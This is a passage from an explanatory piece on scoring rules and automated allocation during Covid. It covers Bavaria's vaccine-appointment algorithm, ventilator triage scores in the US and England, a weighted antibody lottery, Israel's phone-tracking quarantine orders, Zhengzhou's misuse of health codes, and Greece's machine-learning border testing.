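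Reporters at the public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk examined the method that spring. Lünich and Kieslich (2022), who also ran an experiment on whether people or algorithms should allocate vaccines, summarise the reporters' findings in *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference on the legitimacy*. The system used age as the score and invited people with higher scores first. People aged 80 and over kept their true age as their score, while everyone younger received a random score between 80 and 100. The designers presumably wanted to keep a 30-year-old nurse from waiting behind every pensioner in the group.

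There are 21 whole numbers from 80 to 100, and 20 of them are higher than 80. A younger person therefore had a 20 in 21 chance, or about 95 per cent, of outranking someone aged exactly 80. In the remaining cases the two tied. For an older person of age a, the chance of losing to any one younger person was:

(100 − a) ÷ 21

Suppose there are 210 younger people in the group. On average, ten of them get each value, and they line up around the older people like this:

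| Older person's age | Younger people ahead | Level | Behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 200 | 10 | 0 |
| 85 | 150 | 10 | 50 |
| 90 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 95 | 50 | 10 | 150 |

An 80-year-old could never rank ahead of a younger person and could at best tie with one. She also ranked behind everybody older than herself. A 90-year-old had the same chance against a younger person as in a plain lottery. Most people over 80 are under 90, so most of them would have done better if the state had held a plain lottery.

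The designers could have avoided this by picking each younger person's value at random from the actual ages of the over-80s who had registered. The two groups would then have had equal chances overall, though 80-year-olds would still have ranked last in the older group.

According to Lünich and Kieslich, only a few 80-year-olds received appointments, people complained, and staff had to contact the group manually. Local officials had less power than Stanford's managers. In a 2021 list of common questions, *Die wichtigsten Fragen rund um das Thema Impfen*, the Bavarian district of Straubing-Bogen said that vaccination centres and district authorities had no influence over the algorithm. It warned that a 25-year-old might get an appointment before an 85-year-old and that nobody could predict when a particular person would get one.

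The same document gives another reason why some young people went first. At the time, AstraZeneca's vaccine arrived most often, and the rules allowed it only for people under 65. Some younger people would therefore have received early appointments under any scoring rule, so a complaint about one of them does not by itself prove that the random ages were to blame.

The state's health ministry, the Bayerisches Gesundheitsministerium, rejected the criticism on 25 March in *Gesundheitsministerium weist Kritik an BayIMCO zurück* (2021) ("health ministry rejects criticism of BayIMCO"). It called the algorithm balanced and said it needed one to weigh age, illness and occupation within the priority groups. About 68 per cent of people over 80 had received a first dose. Of the more than 500,000 over-80s who had registered, about 8,900 had yet to receive an invitation, and some of those were duplicate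 entries. Some centres had begun phoning people over 80, and the ministry was preparing reminders for those who had registered online.

These figures suggest that the rule delayed people rather than permanently excluding them. They don't show how long the delays were, or whether 80-year-olds waited longer than 90-year-olds, because the ministry counted everyone over 80 together. Even a few weeks' delay mattered for the age group in most danger. The ministry added that the system invited people over 80 according to age, which is consistent with the reporters' findings. The youngest of them came last because the system used their true ages alongside random values for everyone else.

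The ministry also said that it kept the details secret to prevent abuse and manipulation. That concern may have been justified. If a second registration produced a new random value, people could have kept registering until they drew a high one, and the ministry did have trouble with multiple registrations. But the secrecy meant that an 80-year-old who asked why she was still waiting could not get a full answer, and outside statisticians could not point out the error. The issue became moot later in 2021, when the ministry ended the priority order in vaccination centres.

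### What a trial run would have shown

Andrew Beam, an epidemiologist at Harvard, told Ross and Brodwin that Stanford's developers may have trusted the formula because they understood every factor in it. He suggested the developers could have asked staff to enter their job, age and level of training, and then checked who would get a dose.

They could also have run the formula on the hospital's own staff list, taken the first 5,000 people by score and counted how many were in each job. They would have found seven of the roughly 1,300 residents and fellows. The count by job matters because a list of 5,000 names can look sensible to someone who doesn't notice who is missing.

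The outcome also depended on the number of doses. With 10,000 doses, most residents would have qualified, and the managers might have approved the formula. Supply was uncertain that week. A spokeswoman told Palo Alto Online that the revised allocations would come out of the first 3,900 doses. It would have been sensible to test the formula with different numbers of doses to see who would lose their place if fewer arrived.

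Bavarian officials could have run their rule on the registrations they already held and calculated the average place in the queue for each year of age. They would have found 80-year-olds at the very back, behind both 30-year-olds and 90-year-olds. They could also have found this without the registrations, since the calculation with 210 people takes a few minutes on paper.

A trial run only helps if somebody with the power to change the rule sees the result and is willing to act on it. England's education department knew before results day that its model would be unfair to some pupils, and published the grades anyway. If the chief residents were right about the Tuesday, Stanford's managers had also seen the problem two days before they released the list.

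## Ventilator triage scores

Researchers have done trial runs of the scoring rules for ventilators, which Stanford never did for its vaccine formula. American states and hospitals wrote these rules for an emergency in which there were too few ventilators, the machines that breathe for people whose lungs are failing, for all the patients who needed one. A patient who lost a ventilator would probably die. The rules caused alarm in the spring of 2020, especially over how they treated disabled people. There is little evidence that hospitals applied them, so most of what researchers know about their effects comes from testing them on the records of patients who all got a ventilator.

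### Points for failing organs

Most of the plans rely on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. Staff use blood tests and bedside observations to score the brain, lungs, circulation, blood clotting, liver and kidneys from 0 (normal) to 4 each, for a maximum total of 24. Patients with higher totals are generally more likely to die, so the plans use the score as a proxy for the chance of survival.

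New York State's ventilator guideline, refined in 2015, is meant to save the most lives. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2023) break it into three steps in *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline*. Staff first rule out patients whose condition is likely to kill them almost immediately whatever the treatment, such as those with certain kinds of cardiac arrest. They then sort everyone else by SOFA score into red (7 or less), yellow (8 to 11) and blue (12 or more). Blue patients get a ventilator only if one is left over, and a lottery decides who gets one when a colour has more patients than machines. In the last step, a time trial, staff recalculate the score after 48 hours and again after 120, and a patient who is not improving can drop to blue and lose the ventilator to someone else.

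Two American physicians, Douglas White and Bernard Lo, proposed the main alternative, which also considered how long a patient was likely to live after leaving hospital. Their original guideline converted the SOFA score into points and added more points for existing illnesses such as dementia or heart failure. No illness excluded a patient outright, but each could lower the patient's priority.

Both guidelines left some decisions to doctors. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* (Wunsch, Hill and colleagues, 2020) found that some of New York's exclusions needed a clinician to interpret them. New York's published table also had no category for a score of exactly 7, which researchers have since treated as red. White and Lo recommended reassessing patients but did not specify when to do it or give criteria for taking a ventilator away. Hospitals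 generally planned to have a triage committee make the final decision, so that the doctor treating a patient would not also have to decide whether to take away that patient's ventilator.

### One patient under both

Two Miami hospitals modeled their policy on White and Lo's. *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* (Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues, 2021) describes the hospitals' policy in full. Patients receive 1 point for a SOFA score below 6, 2 for a score of 6 to 8, 3 for 9 to 11, and 4 for 12 or more. Staff add 2 points for an illness likely to reduce the patient's chance of living five years, or 4 for one likely to reduce the chance of living one year. Patients with the lowest totals get priority.

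Suppose Marcus and Ruth, both 52, arrive at a hospital with severe Covid on the same day, and only one ventilator is free. Marcus has been on dialysis for years because his kidneys have failed, while Ruth was healthy until last week.

| | Marcus | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 3 | 4 |
| Circulation | 1 | 4 |
| Kidneys | 4 | 1 |
| Brain, clotting and liver | 0 | 1 |
| **SOFA score** | **8** | **10** |
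| **New York category** | **Yellow** | **Yellow** |
| Miami points for SOFA | 2 | 3 |
| Miami points for existing illness | 2 | 0 |
| **Miami total** | **4** | **3** |

In New York, Ruth and Marcus would draw lots for the ventilator. In Miami, Ruth's total score puts her in the top priority group and Marcus's puts him in the second, so she would get it, although Covid has damaged her organs far more than his.

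Four of the 8 points in Marcus's SOFA score come from kidney damage done years before he caught the virus. Without them, he would be in New York's red category and would get one point for his SOFA score in Miami. The Miami policy counts his kidneys twice, once in the SOFA score and once as an existing illness. Recovering from Covid would not remove those 4 points. In the version of New York's rule that Walsh and colleagues simulated, anyone still scoring above 7 after five days went to the back of the queue. To avoid that, Marcus would need a combined score of 3 or less for his other five organs.

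Kidney failure is more common among Black Americans, so a flaw in the SOFA score's kidney measure can create racial bias. Colorado adopted a modified SOFA score in 2021 because of concern that the kidney measure was biased (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024, *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*).

### The case for a score

A hospital that runs out of ventilators has to refuse some patients whether or not it has a rule for choosing. If it has none, the ventilators go to whoever arrived first, or each doctor decides alone. Gershengorn and colleagues wrote that health workers and the public largely agree in rejecting first come, first served. Walsh and colleagues found serious faults in New York's guideline, but still thought that a score makes decisions more consistent and transparent, lets others hold the hospital to account, and might spare staff some distress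 and guilt.

Doctors and nurses in Britain had no national rule of this kind. The Irish Times' *UK's NHS 'teetered on brink of collapse' during Covid pandemic, inquiry finds* (2026) reported that 80 per cent of healthcare professionals said they had acted against their values during the pandemic. Some felt they were "playing God" because they could not give everyone the treatment they needed. A score would have spared staff from improvising the criteria, though it would not have produced more beds.

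### Disability and England's frailty scale

Disabled people had two objections to these plans. One was that the plans might treat a long-standing disability as a sign that someone would die of Covid, a problem that better measurement can fix. The other was that it is wrong to rank people by how long they will live, even if the prediction is accurate, because people with serious chronic conditions would repeatedly lose to healthier people. White and Lo's supporters could answer that a ventilator does more good if it gives someone twenty more years rather than one, and more data can't settle that disagreement.

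White and Lo revised their guideline on 22 April 2020 over concerns that the original broke American anti-discrimination law. Wunsch and colleagues found the new version so hard to turn into explicit criteria that they tested the original instead. Some states that built on the revision, including Colorado, went back to lists of specific diagnoses to make it workable.

England had a similar dispute a month earlier. On 21 March 2020 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidance for the NHS, published a rapid guideline on critical care. Hempsons' *COVID-19 and Critical Care* (2020), a law firm's note, described its admission algorithm as centred on frailty, which staff were to assess as soon as a patient reached hospital, whether or not the patient had Covid. The guideline used the Clinical Frailty Scale, which runs from 1 for very fit people to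 9 for the terminally ill and depends heavily on how much daily help a person needs. The scale works reasonably well for an 85-year-old whose health is declining, but a 30-year-old with cerebral palsy may have needed help with washing and dressing since childhood, and that need is a poor guide to her chance of surviving pneumonia.

Patient groups objected, and NICE changed the guideline within four days. According to its change log (NICE, 2020), on 25 March it told staff to use the scale only as part of a wider assessment, and not to use it for younger people or for people with stable long-term disabilities, learning disabilities or autism. It amended the guideline again on 31 March to clarify the algorithm.

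NICE (2025) told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that its guidance does not override clinical judgement and that clinicians can depart from it with good reason. That was its formal status, but an overstretched hospital may treat a national flowchart as an instruction. Goodwin, Shelton and Weiner argue in *Frailty and the value of a human in Covid times* that the guideline made frailty an implicit means of rationing at a time when people feared the NHS would be overwhelmed.

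Officials also drafted a points system for England. The BBC's *Covid inquiry told top NHS doctor was terrified* reported that it scored Covid patients on age, frailty and chronic conditions. If services became overwhelmed, anyone with more than eight points would not have been admitted to intensive care. People over 80 started with six points, so three more for frailty or chronic illness would have ruled them out. Anyone with less than six months to live automatically got nine. The NHS never adopted the draft as national guidance.

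### Do the scores pick the right patients?

Wunsch and colleagues applied both American guidelines to 40,439 intensive care admissions from 2014 and 2015, all of patients who had been on a ventilator. New York's guideline put 8.9 per cent of the admissions in the lowest priority category, and White and Lo's put 4.3 per cent there. Of the 4,695 admissions that at least one guideline put in that category, the two agreed on only 655, about one in seven. Neither guideline was used in these patients' care, and 39 per cent of New York's lowest group survived to leave hospital, as did 56 per cent of White and Lo's.

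SOFA scores also depended on when the tests were taken. When the researchers used the worst readings from each patient's first day in intensive care instead of the first, 60 per cent of the scores changed, and nearly a fifth changed by two points or more. Marcus would have been classed as red if his score had been one point lower.

These patients were treated before the pandemic, when ventilators were not in short supply. Walsh and colleagues instead studied a real surge, using records of 674 patients on ventilators at one New York City hospital system in spring 2020. They simulated what would have happened if staff had applied the state's guideline once demand passed 95 per cent of the usual supply. The simulated crisis began on 31 March and lasted 15 days. On average, about 164 patients were refused a ventilator or lost theirs, and 44.4 per cent of them had survived in reality. Among the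 patients who received the freed ventilators, the real survival rate was 34.8 per cent. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.06), so chance might explain it. Even so, a rule meant to save lives should have given the freed ventilators to patients with a clearly higher survival rate than those who went without.

About 154 of the 164 patients who lost out already had a ventilator and lost it at a time-trial reassessment. Many were recovering slowly, as Covid patients often did. Almost half of the 164 had been on a ventilator for at least a week and had either a middling score or a low one that was not improving. Of that group, 61 per cent had survived. The guideline also chose at random among blue patients, ignoring how ill each one was.

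Missing tests distorted the scores further. Staff and researchers usually count a missing result as normal, so a patient can look healthy because nobody has had time to test him. Nearly a third of the patients ranked red on arrival lacked at least three of the six organ scores. Only a fifth of these survived, about the same share as in the blue group.

Walsh and colleagues then tried a small change to the rule, splitting the blue group by SOFA score. Only 25.3 per cent of the patients who lost out under the revised rule had actually survived. This is encouraging, although they tested the change on the same patients whose records had revealed the problem.

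### Race, and the value of a finer ranking

Critics feared that the scores would give Black and Hispanic patients lower priority, because poverty and discrimination leave them with more chronic illness. Gershengorn and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,127 patients in Miami between May and July 2020. Nine medical students helped to score the patients every day, partly to test whether a hospital could do it fast enough. After adjustment for age, income and other factors, Black patients' worst priority scores were the same as White patients' on average, and Hispanic patients' were 2 per cent lower (better), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding existing illnesses to the SOFA score moved 16 per cent of Black patients and the same share of White patients down the ranking.

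The result is reassuring, but the researchers did not test the tie-breakers, which included age, and equal scores are fair only if they predict death equally well for each group. Patients without insurance scored about a third lower than patients on public insurance. They might have been healthier, but the policy counted only recorded illnesses, and people who can't afford a doctor have fewer illnesses on record.

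Among the admissions Wunsch and colleagues studied, Hispanic patients made up 6.4 per cent of White and Lo's lowest group and 3.5 per cent of the highest. Walsh and colleagues found no sign that New York's guideline widened racial gaps, but they did not know the race of a third of their patients.

Herington and colleagues got a different result again. They simulated several rules on 3,707 admissions to a hospital system in Rochester, New York, between April 2020 and May 2021, with one ventilator for every two patients. They assumed that anyone who didn't get a ventilator would die, and counted how many more people each rule saved than a plain lottery. The table gives lives saved per 1,000 patients.

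| Rule | All | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest first, in ten-year bands | 29.1 | 101.6 | 144.2 | 4.4 |
| Colorado, 2020 (SOFA, illness and age) | 26.3 | 86.0 | 109.2 | 7.7 |
| Lowest SOFA score first | 16.6 | 41.1 | 44.8 | 12.4 |
| New York | 13.1 | 16.1 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| Maryland (SOFA and illness) | 8.5 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 8.1 |

Earlier simulations on Covid patients had found that such rules disadvantaged Black and Hispanic patients. In Rochester, most of the rules favoured these groups, partly because they were younger, with average ages of 56 and 53 against 64 for White patients. A gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, and they suspect that sicker Black and Hispanic patients went to the city's other large hospital system. If so, the finding partly reflects which patients used which hospital, and a state could not assume that its rule would have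 the same effect everywhere.

New York's guideline treated Black, Hispanic and White patients most equally but saved fewer lives than every other rule except Maryland's. Herington and colleagues call this "levelling down", because switching to a better-performing rule would save many more Black and Hispanic patients with little harm to White patients. But the rules that saved the most lives used age, and their legal status is uncertain.

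New York's guideline performed poorly because 86 per cent of patients in Rochester had a SOFA score of 7 or less, so they were all put in the red category and chosen by lottery. A finer ranking would have saved more people, but it would also have let a one-point difference decide who lived, when a repeat blood test might have reversed that difference. The simulation probably overstates how well the guideline works, because it left out time trials, which caused most of the harm in New York City.

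### Feared harm and documented harm

All of these deaths are simulated. Walsh and colleagues cite one real case of ventilator rationing in New York City in spring 2020, which followed the state's guideline. Other cases may have gone unpublished, but one is far fewer than the 164 patients in their simulation of a single hospital system. The Miami hospitals had not used their policy when Gershengorn and colleagues wrote about it. For most patients, then, the scores were a threat that was never carried out. The fear was still reasonable, since hospitals in New York City came close enough to running out of ventilators that officials were preparing to ration them.

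The documented harm in Britain came mainly from the shortage and from decisions made without any score. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems* (2026) found that the health service had come close to collapse. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the inquiry, wrote that "we coped, but only just". The inquiry's *Module 3 Report 'In Brief' summary* reports that some seriously ill patients did not get into intensive care. Some families learned only after a death or discharge that doctors had decided in advance not to attempt resuscitation, and doctors reportedly imposed some of these decisions inappropriately.

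At a 2024 hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a witness described evidence that patients in overloaded critical care units were less likely to leave hospital alive. This is a correlation, but no method of ranking patients would have removed the harm it describes.

In her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report*, Hallett said that clinicians had worried about the lack of guidance on whom to treat if critical care ran out. The Intensive Care Society's *Assessing whether COVID-19 patients will benefit from critical care* advised that the usual legal and ethical rules should apply while units had capacity or other hospitals could help. It gave less help to doctors when their own unit and every nearby unit were full.

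The UK Covid-19 Inquiry wants the four UK governments to fill this gap by publishing a framework for allocating adult intensive care when it is full. They would have to consult the public, define the level of strain that triggers the framework, explain doctors' legal duties and report openly on any use of it. Hallett gave them six months, until 19 September 2026, to publish a plan and timetable. In August the inquiry had not yet received a response from any of them.

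### Drawing lots instead

A lottery avoids judging whose life is worth more, but the public likes the idea much less than ethicists do. *Lottery or Triage?* (Thomas, Roope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,380 people in 14 countries between November 2020 and May 2021. Each person read about a clinic with 500 vaccine doses for 1,000 nurses. Half read that a lottery chose the nurses, and half that an independent committee of doctors picked those who would benefit most. On average, people rated the lottery 37 out of 100 for appropriateness and the committee 61. The committee scored higher in every country, though the lottery's average rating ranged from 21 in Chile to 62 in India.

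The experiment does not show that people would accept a ventilator score. The committee was made up of human experts who had each nurse's medical history, and losing a place in a vaccine queue is much less serious than losing a ventilator. But the aversion to chance does seem to extend to life-and-death choices. Thomas and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Dutch students had to choose which of two patients got the only hospital bed. Most said the two were equally deserving, yet only 17 per cent were willing to toss a coin.

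Pittsburgh's main hospital system ran a lottery in December 2021 for an antibody drug that protected people with weak immune systems from Covid. It had 450 doses for the 10,834 patients in the group at highest risk. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) explains that the hospitals found these patients through their medical records, so nobody had to know about the drug or ask for it. Patients from the most deprived neighbourhoods got two entries and everyone else got one, which gave those from deprived neighbourhoods a chance of about 7 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent for the rest.

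The weighting worked as intended. People from deprived neighbourhoods won 29.1 per cent of the doses, compared with 16.6 per cent in simulations of a plain lottery. Black patients' share rose from 7.1 to 9.1 per cent, although state rules barred the hospitals from using race directly.

But only 125 of the 450 winners received the drug. Many declined it, and staff could not reach 86 winners by phone. Of the 402 White winners, 118 received the drug, compared with 3 of the 41 Black winners. Supplies improved within weeks, and the hospitals eventually offered everyone in the group a dose, but a patient who loses a draw for a ventilator does not get a second chance.

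## Automated quarantine orders in Israel and China

In 2020 Israel issued automated quarantine orders to hundreds of thousands of people. The Shin Bet, the country's domestic security service, searched phone records for people who had been near a Covid patient, and the Health Ministry texted them orders to isolate. In China, phone apps gave each person a colour that determined where they could go. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou used those colours to keep bank customers from protesting.

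### From a phone match to an order

The Shin Bet had used its tracking system against terrorism before the government turned it on the epidemic, as Verfassungsblog (2021) explained. Tracking ran from 17 March to 8 June 2020 and resumed on 1 July, when cases rose again. The Supreme Court of Israel's *בג"ץ 6732/20* (2021), a judgment on the programme's legality, describes the steps:

1. The Health Ministry sent the Shin Bet the details of a person who had tested positive.
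2. The Shin Bet worked out where the patient's phone had been over the previous 14 days and looked for other phones nearby. It could use location data and records of communications, but not the content of conversations.
3. It sent the ministry a list of contacts.
4. The ministry texted each of them an order to isolate, for up to two weeks.

A contact meant someone who had spent at least 15 minutes within two metres of the patient, according to *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies*, an October 2020 audit by the State Comptroller of Israel. The procedure did not include calling contacts to ask where they had been. The government told the court that the system was automatic and fast, and Justice Noam Solberg, who defended it, wrote that people were involved only at its edges.

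### Neighbours on different floors

Phone location data shows roughly where a phone is, but does not establish that two people were close together. Justice Isaac Amit noted that the system could record people on separate floors of a building as having met. His colleague Daphne Barak-Erez gave the example of people with a wall between them.

Suppose Noa has Covid and lives on the fifth floor. Avi, who has never met her, lives directly below on the second floor. Their phones are at almost the same point on the map for eight hours every night, so Avi easily passes the 15-minute test. The test filters out people who walk past a patient in the street, but not those who live or work on the other side of a wall or ceiling.

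The exact precision of the Shin Bet's system is not public. If its estimates could be 20 metres out, it would have to search a circle with a radius of about 20 metres to avoid missing real contacts. That circle covers 100 times the area of one with a two-metre radius, and in a tower block it includes every floor.

The State Comptroller, who audits the government, found that the Shin Bet had located 499,577 contacts by 3 August 2020, an average of 11.6 for each patient it examined. In mid-September, interviewers who phoned patients were identifying between 3.4 and 4.9 contacts per patient. Some of the extra contacts would have been strangers on a bus whom the patient could not have named, and others would have been people like Avi.

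### How many orders were wrong

Amit's opinion gives the fullest official count of orders and appeals.

| 1 July to 2 December 2020 | People | Share of those texted |
|---|---|---|
| Received a text ordering isolation | 878,048 | 100% |
| Appealed | 580,083 | 66% |
| Won their appeal | 346,831 | 39.5% |

He assumed that many of those who did not appeal had not known how or had failed to get through, and that some of them would have won. He added more than 50,000 people to account for this and estimated that about 400,000 had been isolated without good reason. If each spent three or four days at home before winning an appeal, they lost 1.2 to 1.6 million days in total.

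The 400,000 is an estimate, and even the number of successful appeals is an imperfect measure of error. It counts how often the ministry accepted people's accounts, and those who wanted to return to work had a reason to distort them. But the ministry rarely found grounds to reject an appeal. From 1 July to 26 August it accepted 62 per cent of appeals, rejected 13 per cent and closed the rest for other reasons, according to the State Comptroller of Israel's *Epidemiological Studies to Break the Chain of Transmission*.

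Few of the people isolated were infected. Arab News reported Health Ministry figures for almost the same period as Amit's count, starting in July and ending shortly after his does. Tracking had sent 950,000 people into quarantine, of whom 46,000 (about 4.8 per cent) were infected. Interviews had sent about 900,000, of whom 63,000 (7 per cent) were infected. Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler of the Israel Democracy Institute, a think tank, disputed these figures and believed that tracking had found far fewer cases than interviews had.

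Most people who meet a Covid patient do not catch the virus, so a contact who stayed healthy was not necessarily quarantined by mistake. The infection rate among tracked contacts is therefore more informative when compared with the rate among contacts found by interview. The gap was fairly small in the ministry's figures. The State Comptroller had found a far bigger one that summer, when about 3.5 per cent of tracked contacts tested positive, compared with about 24 per cent of those found by interview. However, patients in interviews often named only the people they lived with, who were the most likely to be infected. The ministry said the tracking figure rose to 7.3 per cent in the second round once it allowed for family members and duplicates.

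### Getting out of isolation

To appeal, a recipient asked the ministry to re-examine the data, and the ministry could send difficult cases back to the Shin Bet. If it rejected an appeal, the law required it to give reasons within 24 hours. The recipient had to stay in isolation until the ministry decided.

A day's wait is short compared with two weeks of quarantine. But Amit's assumption of three or four days also includes the time people took to file the appeal, so a day labourer could lose most of a week's pay even if he won.

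Recipients also had little information with which to challenge an order. The text said they had been near a patient at a certain place and time, but not who the patient was. Avi could say he had been asleep in his own flat, but he could not know that the patient had been asleep three floors above him. The State Comptroller advised the ministry to make the texts reflect the location findings more precisely. Mentioning the uncertainty might have prompted more appeals, but it might also have led some infected people to ignore the order.

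### The government's case

The government argued that interviews missed people because patients forgot whom they had met or would not say. Its lawyers told the court that an interview began three to seven hours after the diagnosis and could take another four to twelve hours.

Interviewers were slow to start in the summer of 2020. The State Comptroller reviewed 76 interviews from the Jerusalem district office and found that about 64 per cent had started four or more days after the positive result. In 22 interviews, the patient had named only family members or nobody. Israel Hayom (2020) reported that tracking located 394,701 people between 1 July and 26 August, while interviews located 132,762. The newspaper called these people patients, but the audit shows that they were contacts.

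By December the ministry credited tracking with 43,572 confirmed cases that no other method had found. It estimated that isolating them had prevented 43,529 further infections and 366 deaths. The estimate of infections follows from an assumption that each of these people would have infected half a person on average, that each of those would have infected another half, and so on for ten rounds:

43,572 × (0.5 + 0.5² + … + 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 43,529

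The sum in brackets is just under 1, so the ministry counted almost one infection prevented for every case found. That count also assumes that none of these people would have isolated without the text. Amit objected that the total included months when the interviewing service barely existed, and he suspected that the government had neglected the service because it could rely on the Shin Bet.

The number of cases found by tracking is doubtful. The Jerusalem Post's *End Shin Bet surveillance of corona-infected citizens* says that in October the Shin Bet cited a ministry report crediting tracking alone with 59,326 cases. A running total should not fall, but the December figure was lower, probably because the ministry changed its counting method that autumn. In October the ministry told a parliamentary committee that tracking alone found about a quarter of all cases. Under the new method, the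 share fell from 10.6 per cent in early October to 6.2 per cent in early December.

Tracking was most useful early on, when interviewers were few and slow. By late January 2021, tracking and interviews together had identified only 48 per cent of Israel's 598,207 confirmed cases as contacts before diagnosis, according to the State Comptroller of Israel's *Epidemiological Investigations to Break the Covid-19 Infection Chains* (2021).

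### Two court rulings

The first major ruling, *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (2020), concerned who could authorise tracking. Petitioners challenged a government decision that relied on a general clause in the law governing the Shin Bet. On 26 April, the Supreme Court of Israel accepted that the clause could cover a grave and immediate danger such as the epidemic, but held that the government could not rely on it after 30 April and would have to begin passing a law. Chachko (2020), in *The Israeli Supreme Court Checks COVID-19 Electronic Surveillance*, linked the ruling to the principle that the executive needs explicit authority from parliament for such a measure. Two of the three judges also required a special procedure for journalists who fell ill (Library of Congress, 2020).

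Parliament passed a law in July by 48 votes to 23. The law was to last six months, and the government had to renew the authorisation at least every 21 days. Ministers renewed it repeatedly without narrowing it. Parliament dissolved in December after failing to pass a budget, and a constitutional rule automatically extended the law until July 2021.

On 1 March 2021 the court ruled on a challenge from four civil rights groups, leaving the tracking law in place but faulting how the government had used it. Esther Hayut, the court's president, wrote that ministers had never set measurable criteria for when tracking should shrink or stop. Since July 2020 the number of contact-tracing interviewers had tripled to about 3,000, and millions of people had been vaccinated. The government's privacy authority and the Shin Bet itself both wanted tracking used more narrowly. From 14 March the court allowed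 it only for patients who did not cooperate with an interview or who reported no contacts.

Of the 720,000 people who tested positive between September 2020 and mid-April 2021, only about 4,500 refused to cooperate, so the ruling ended mass tracking in practice, although the government later proposed to bring it back. Ynet reported that the State Comptroller objected, saying that too many people had isolated unnecessarily.

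Solberg dissented, arguing that tracking would look like a punishment if it applied only to uncooperative patients, but less so if it applied to everyone. He also trusted a machine with private information more than he trusted thousands of interviewers, who might be tempted to leak it. Barak-Erez preferred interviewers because they could leave out people who had been in the area but had never come close to the patient, so fewer people's details would reach the state.

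### China's health codes

Solberg's worry about singling people out came true in China the following year, though in a different kind of system. Hangzhou introduced a health code in February 2020 through the payment app Alipay, and other cities and provinces soon built their own. People registered with an identity number and answered questions about their health and travel. The authorities combined the answers with other records, which came to include test results, travel and the places where people had scanned in.

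The result was a coloured square code on the person's phone. Under Hangzhou's original rules, green let people move freely, yellow meant up to seven days of isolation, and red meant 14. Guards checked the codes at stations, housing estates, offices and shops. The criteria varied by place and changed with the epidemic. A person's code could therefore turn yellow because they had visited the wrong district or missed a test, and they might not learn which record had caused the change.

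The codes gave officials a simple way to enforce very many individual restrictions. Guards could apply the restrictions without knowing anyone's medical history or judging risk, so they had no way of telling a red code based on an infection from one that an official had ordered for some other purpose.

### Red codes for bank customers

In April 2022 several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' deposits. Savers from across China travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money, and planned another protest for June. As they arrived, many scanned a local code and their Covid health codes turned red, although they had no known contact with a case. They could not move around the city, and some ended up in quarantine.

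Depositors discovered the pattern by comparing their experiences online. Some who had stayed at home scanned a picture of a Zhengzhou code that others had sent them, and their own codes turned red too. An ordinary error in location data could hardly explain this, since the people restricted were hundreds of kilometres away and had little in common except their bank.

On 22 June the city's discipline commission, the Communist Party body that investigates officials, announced that 1,317 depositors had received red codes, 446 of whom had scanned in Zhengzhou and 871 from elsewhere. The commission blamed two officials in the city's Covid command, Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, for deciding on the scheme without authority. Feng lost his posts, Zhang was demoted, and three people who had helped them received lighter penalties.

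The announcement confirmed the abuse, but it came from a party body in the same city and does not settle whether more senior officials knew of or wanted the plan. The punishments also did not get the depositors their money back. They gathered in Zhengzhou again in July, and security staff broke up the protest by force.

### When discretion helps and when it harms

A Zhengzhou depositor and an Israeli with a false match each received an order supposedly based on health data, and neither could see enough of the data to refute it. The causes were almost opposite. Israel's system treated everyone alike and was often wrong because it could not tell when a ceiling separated two people. In Zhengzhou, people chose the targets, and the system made their choice look like a medical finding.

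More human judgement would have helped in Israel. The State Comptroller recommended using the Shin Bet's location data in the interviews, where an interviewer could have asked Noa whether she knew the man on the second floor. That would have taken more staff and delayed some orders, a serious drawback when cases were rising quickly. A compromise would have been to phone first only for matches in shared buildings, which were the most likely to be false.

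Giving officials in Zhengzhou more freedom to change codes would have made the abuse easier. The depositors needed a rule against turning anyone's code red without a recorded medical reason, and someone outside the Covid command to check the record.

The two remedies are compatible, because officials can be allowed to lift orders without being allowed to impose them. Israel could have let staff release people generously after a phone call, and China could have barred officials from adding anyone to the red list by hand. Officials who could only release people might still have favoured their friends, but they could not have stopped the depositors from reaching their bank.

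## Border testing in Greece and cash aid in Togo

In 2020 Israel ordered people to isolate based on phone matches that were often wrong. That summer Greece used machine learning for the narrower task of choosing which arriving travellers to test for Covid. Later that year Togo used it to choose which poor people would get emergency cash. Researchers who had helped build the two systems evaluated them in *Nature*, and both teams reported better results than most other methods available at the time.

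### How Greece chose whom to test

Greece wanted tourists to return, but it could test only about one in six arriving households. New machines for PCR tests, the accurate laboratory kind, took three to six months to obtain, and the country's Covid experts did not trust rapid tests. *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, reports that the government first planned to test arrivals at random. The government then worked with the researchers on Eva, a system that ran at all 40 points of entry from 6 August to 1 November 2020. Eva used reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which software learns from the results of its earlier choices.

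Each household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arriving. The form asked for their country and region, age group, sex, point of entry and destination. The designers left out occupation, which might have helped predict infection, because they thought the question too invasive.

The software grouped travellers by country, and once a week it split off any region whose travellers were testing positive much more often than others from the same country. It could have split groups by age or sex too, but neither improved the predictions that summer, probably because one person filled in the form for a whole family.

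Every day the software estimated each group's infection rate from the previous 14 days of results. Only about two travellers in 1,000 tested positive, so 50 tests would usually find no infections even in a risky group. The software therefore kept a group's estimate close to the average for countries under the same travel rules when the group had few results, and relied mostly on the group's own results when it had many.

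The software then divided the day's tests among the groups at each port or airport and picked people at random within each group. These travelers gave a sample and isolated for a day or two until their results came back.

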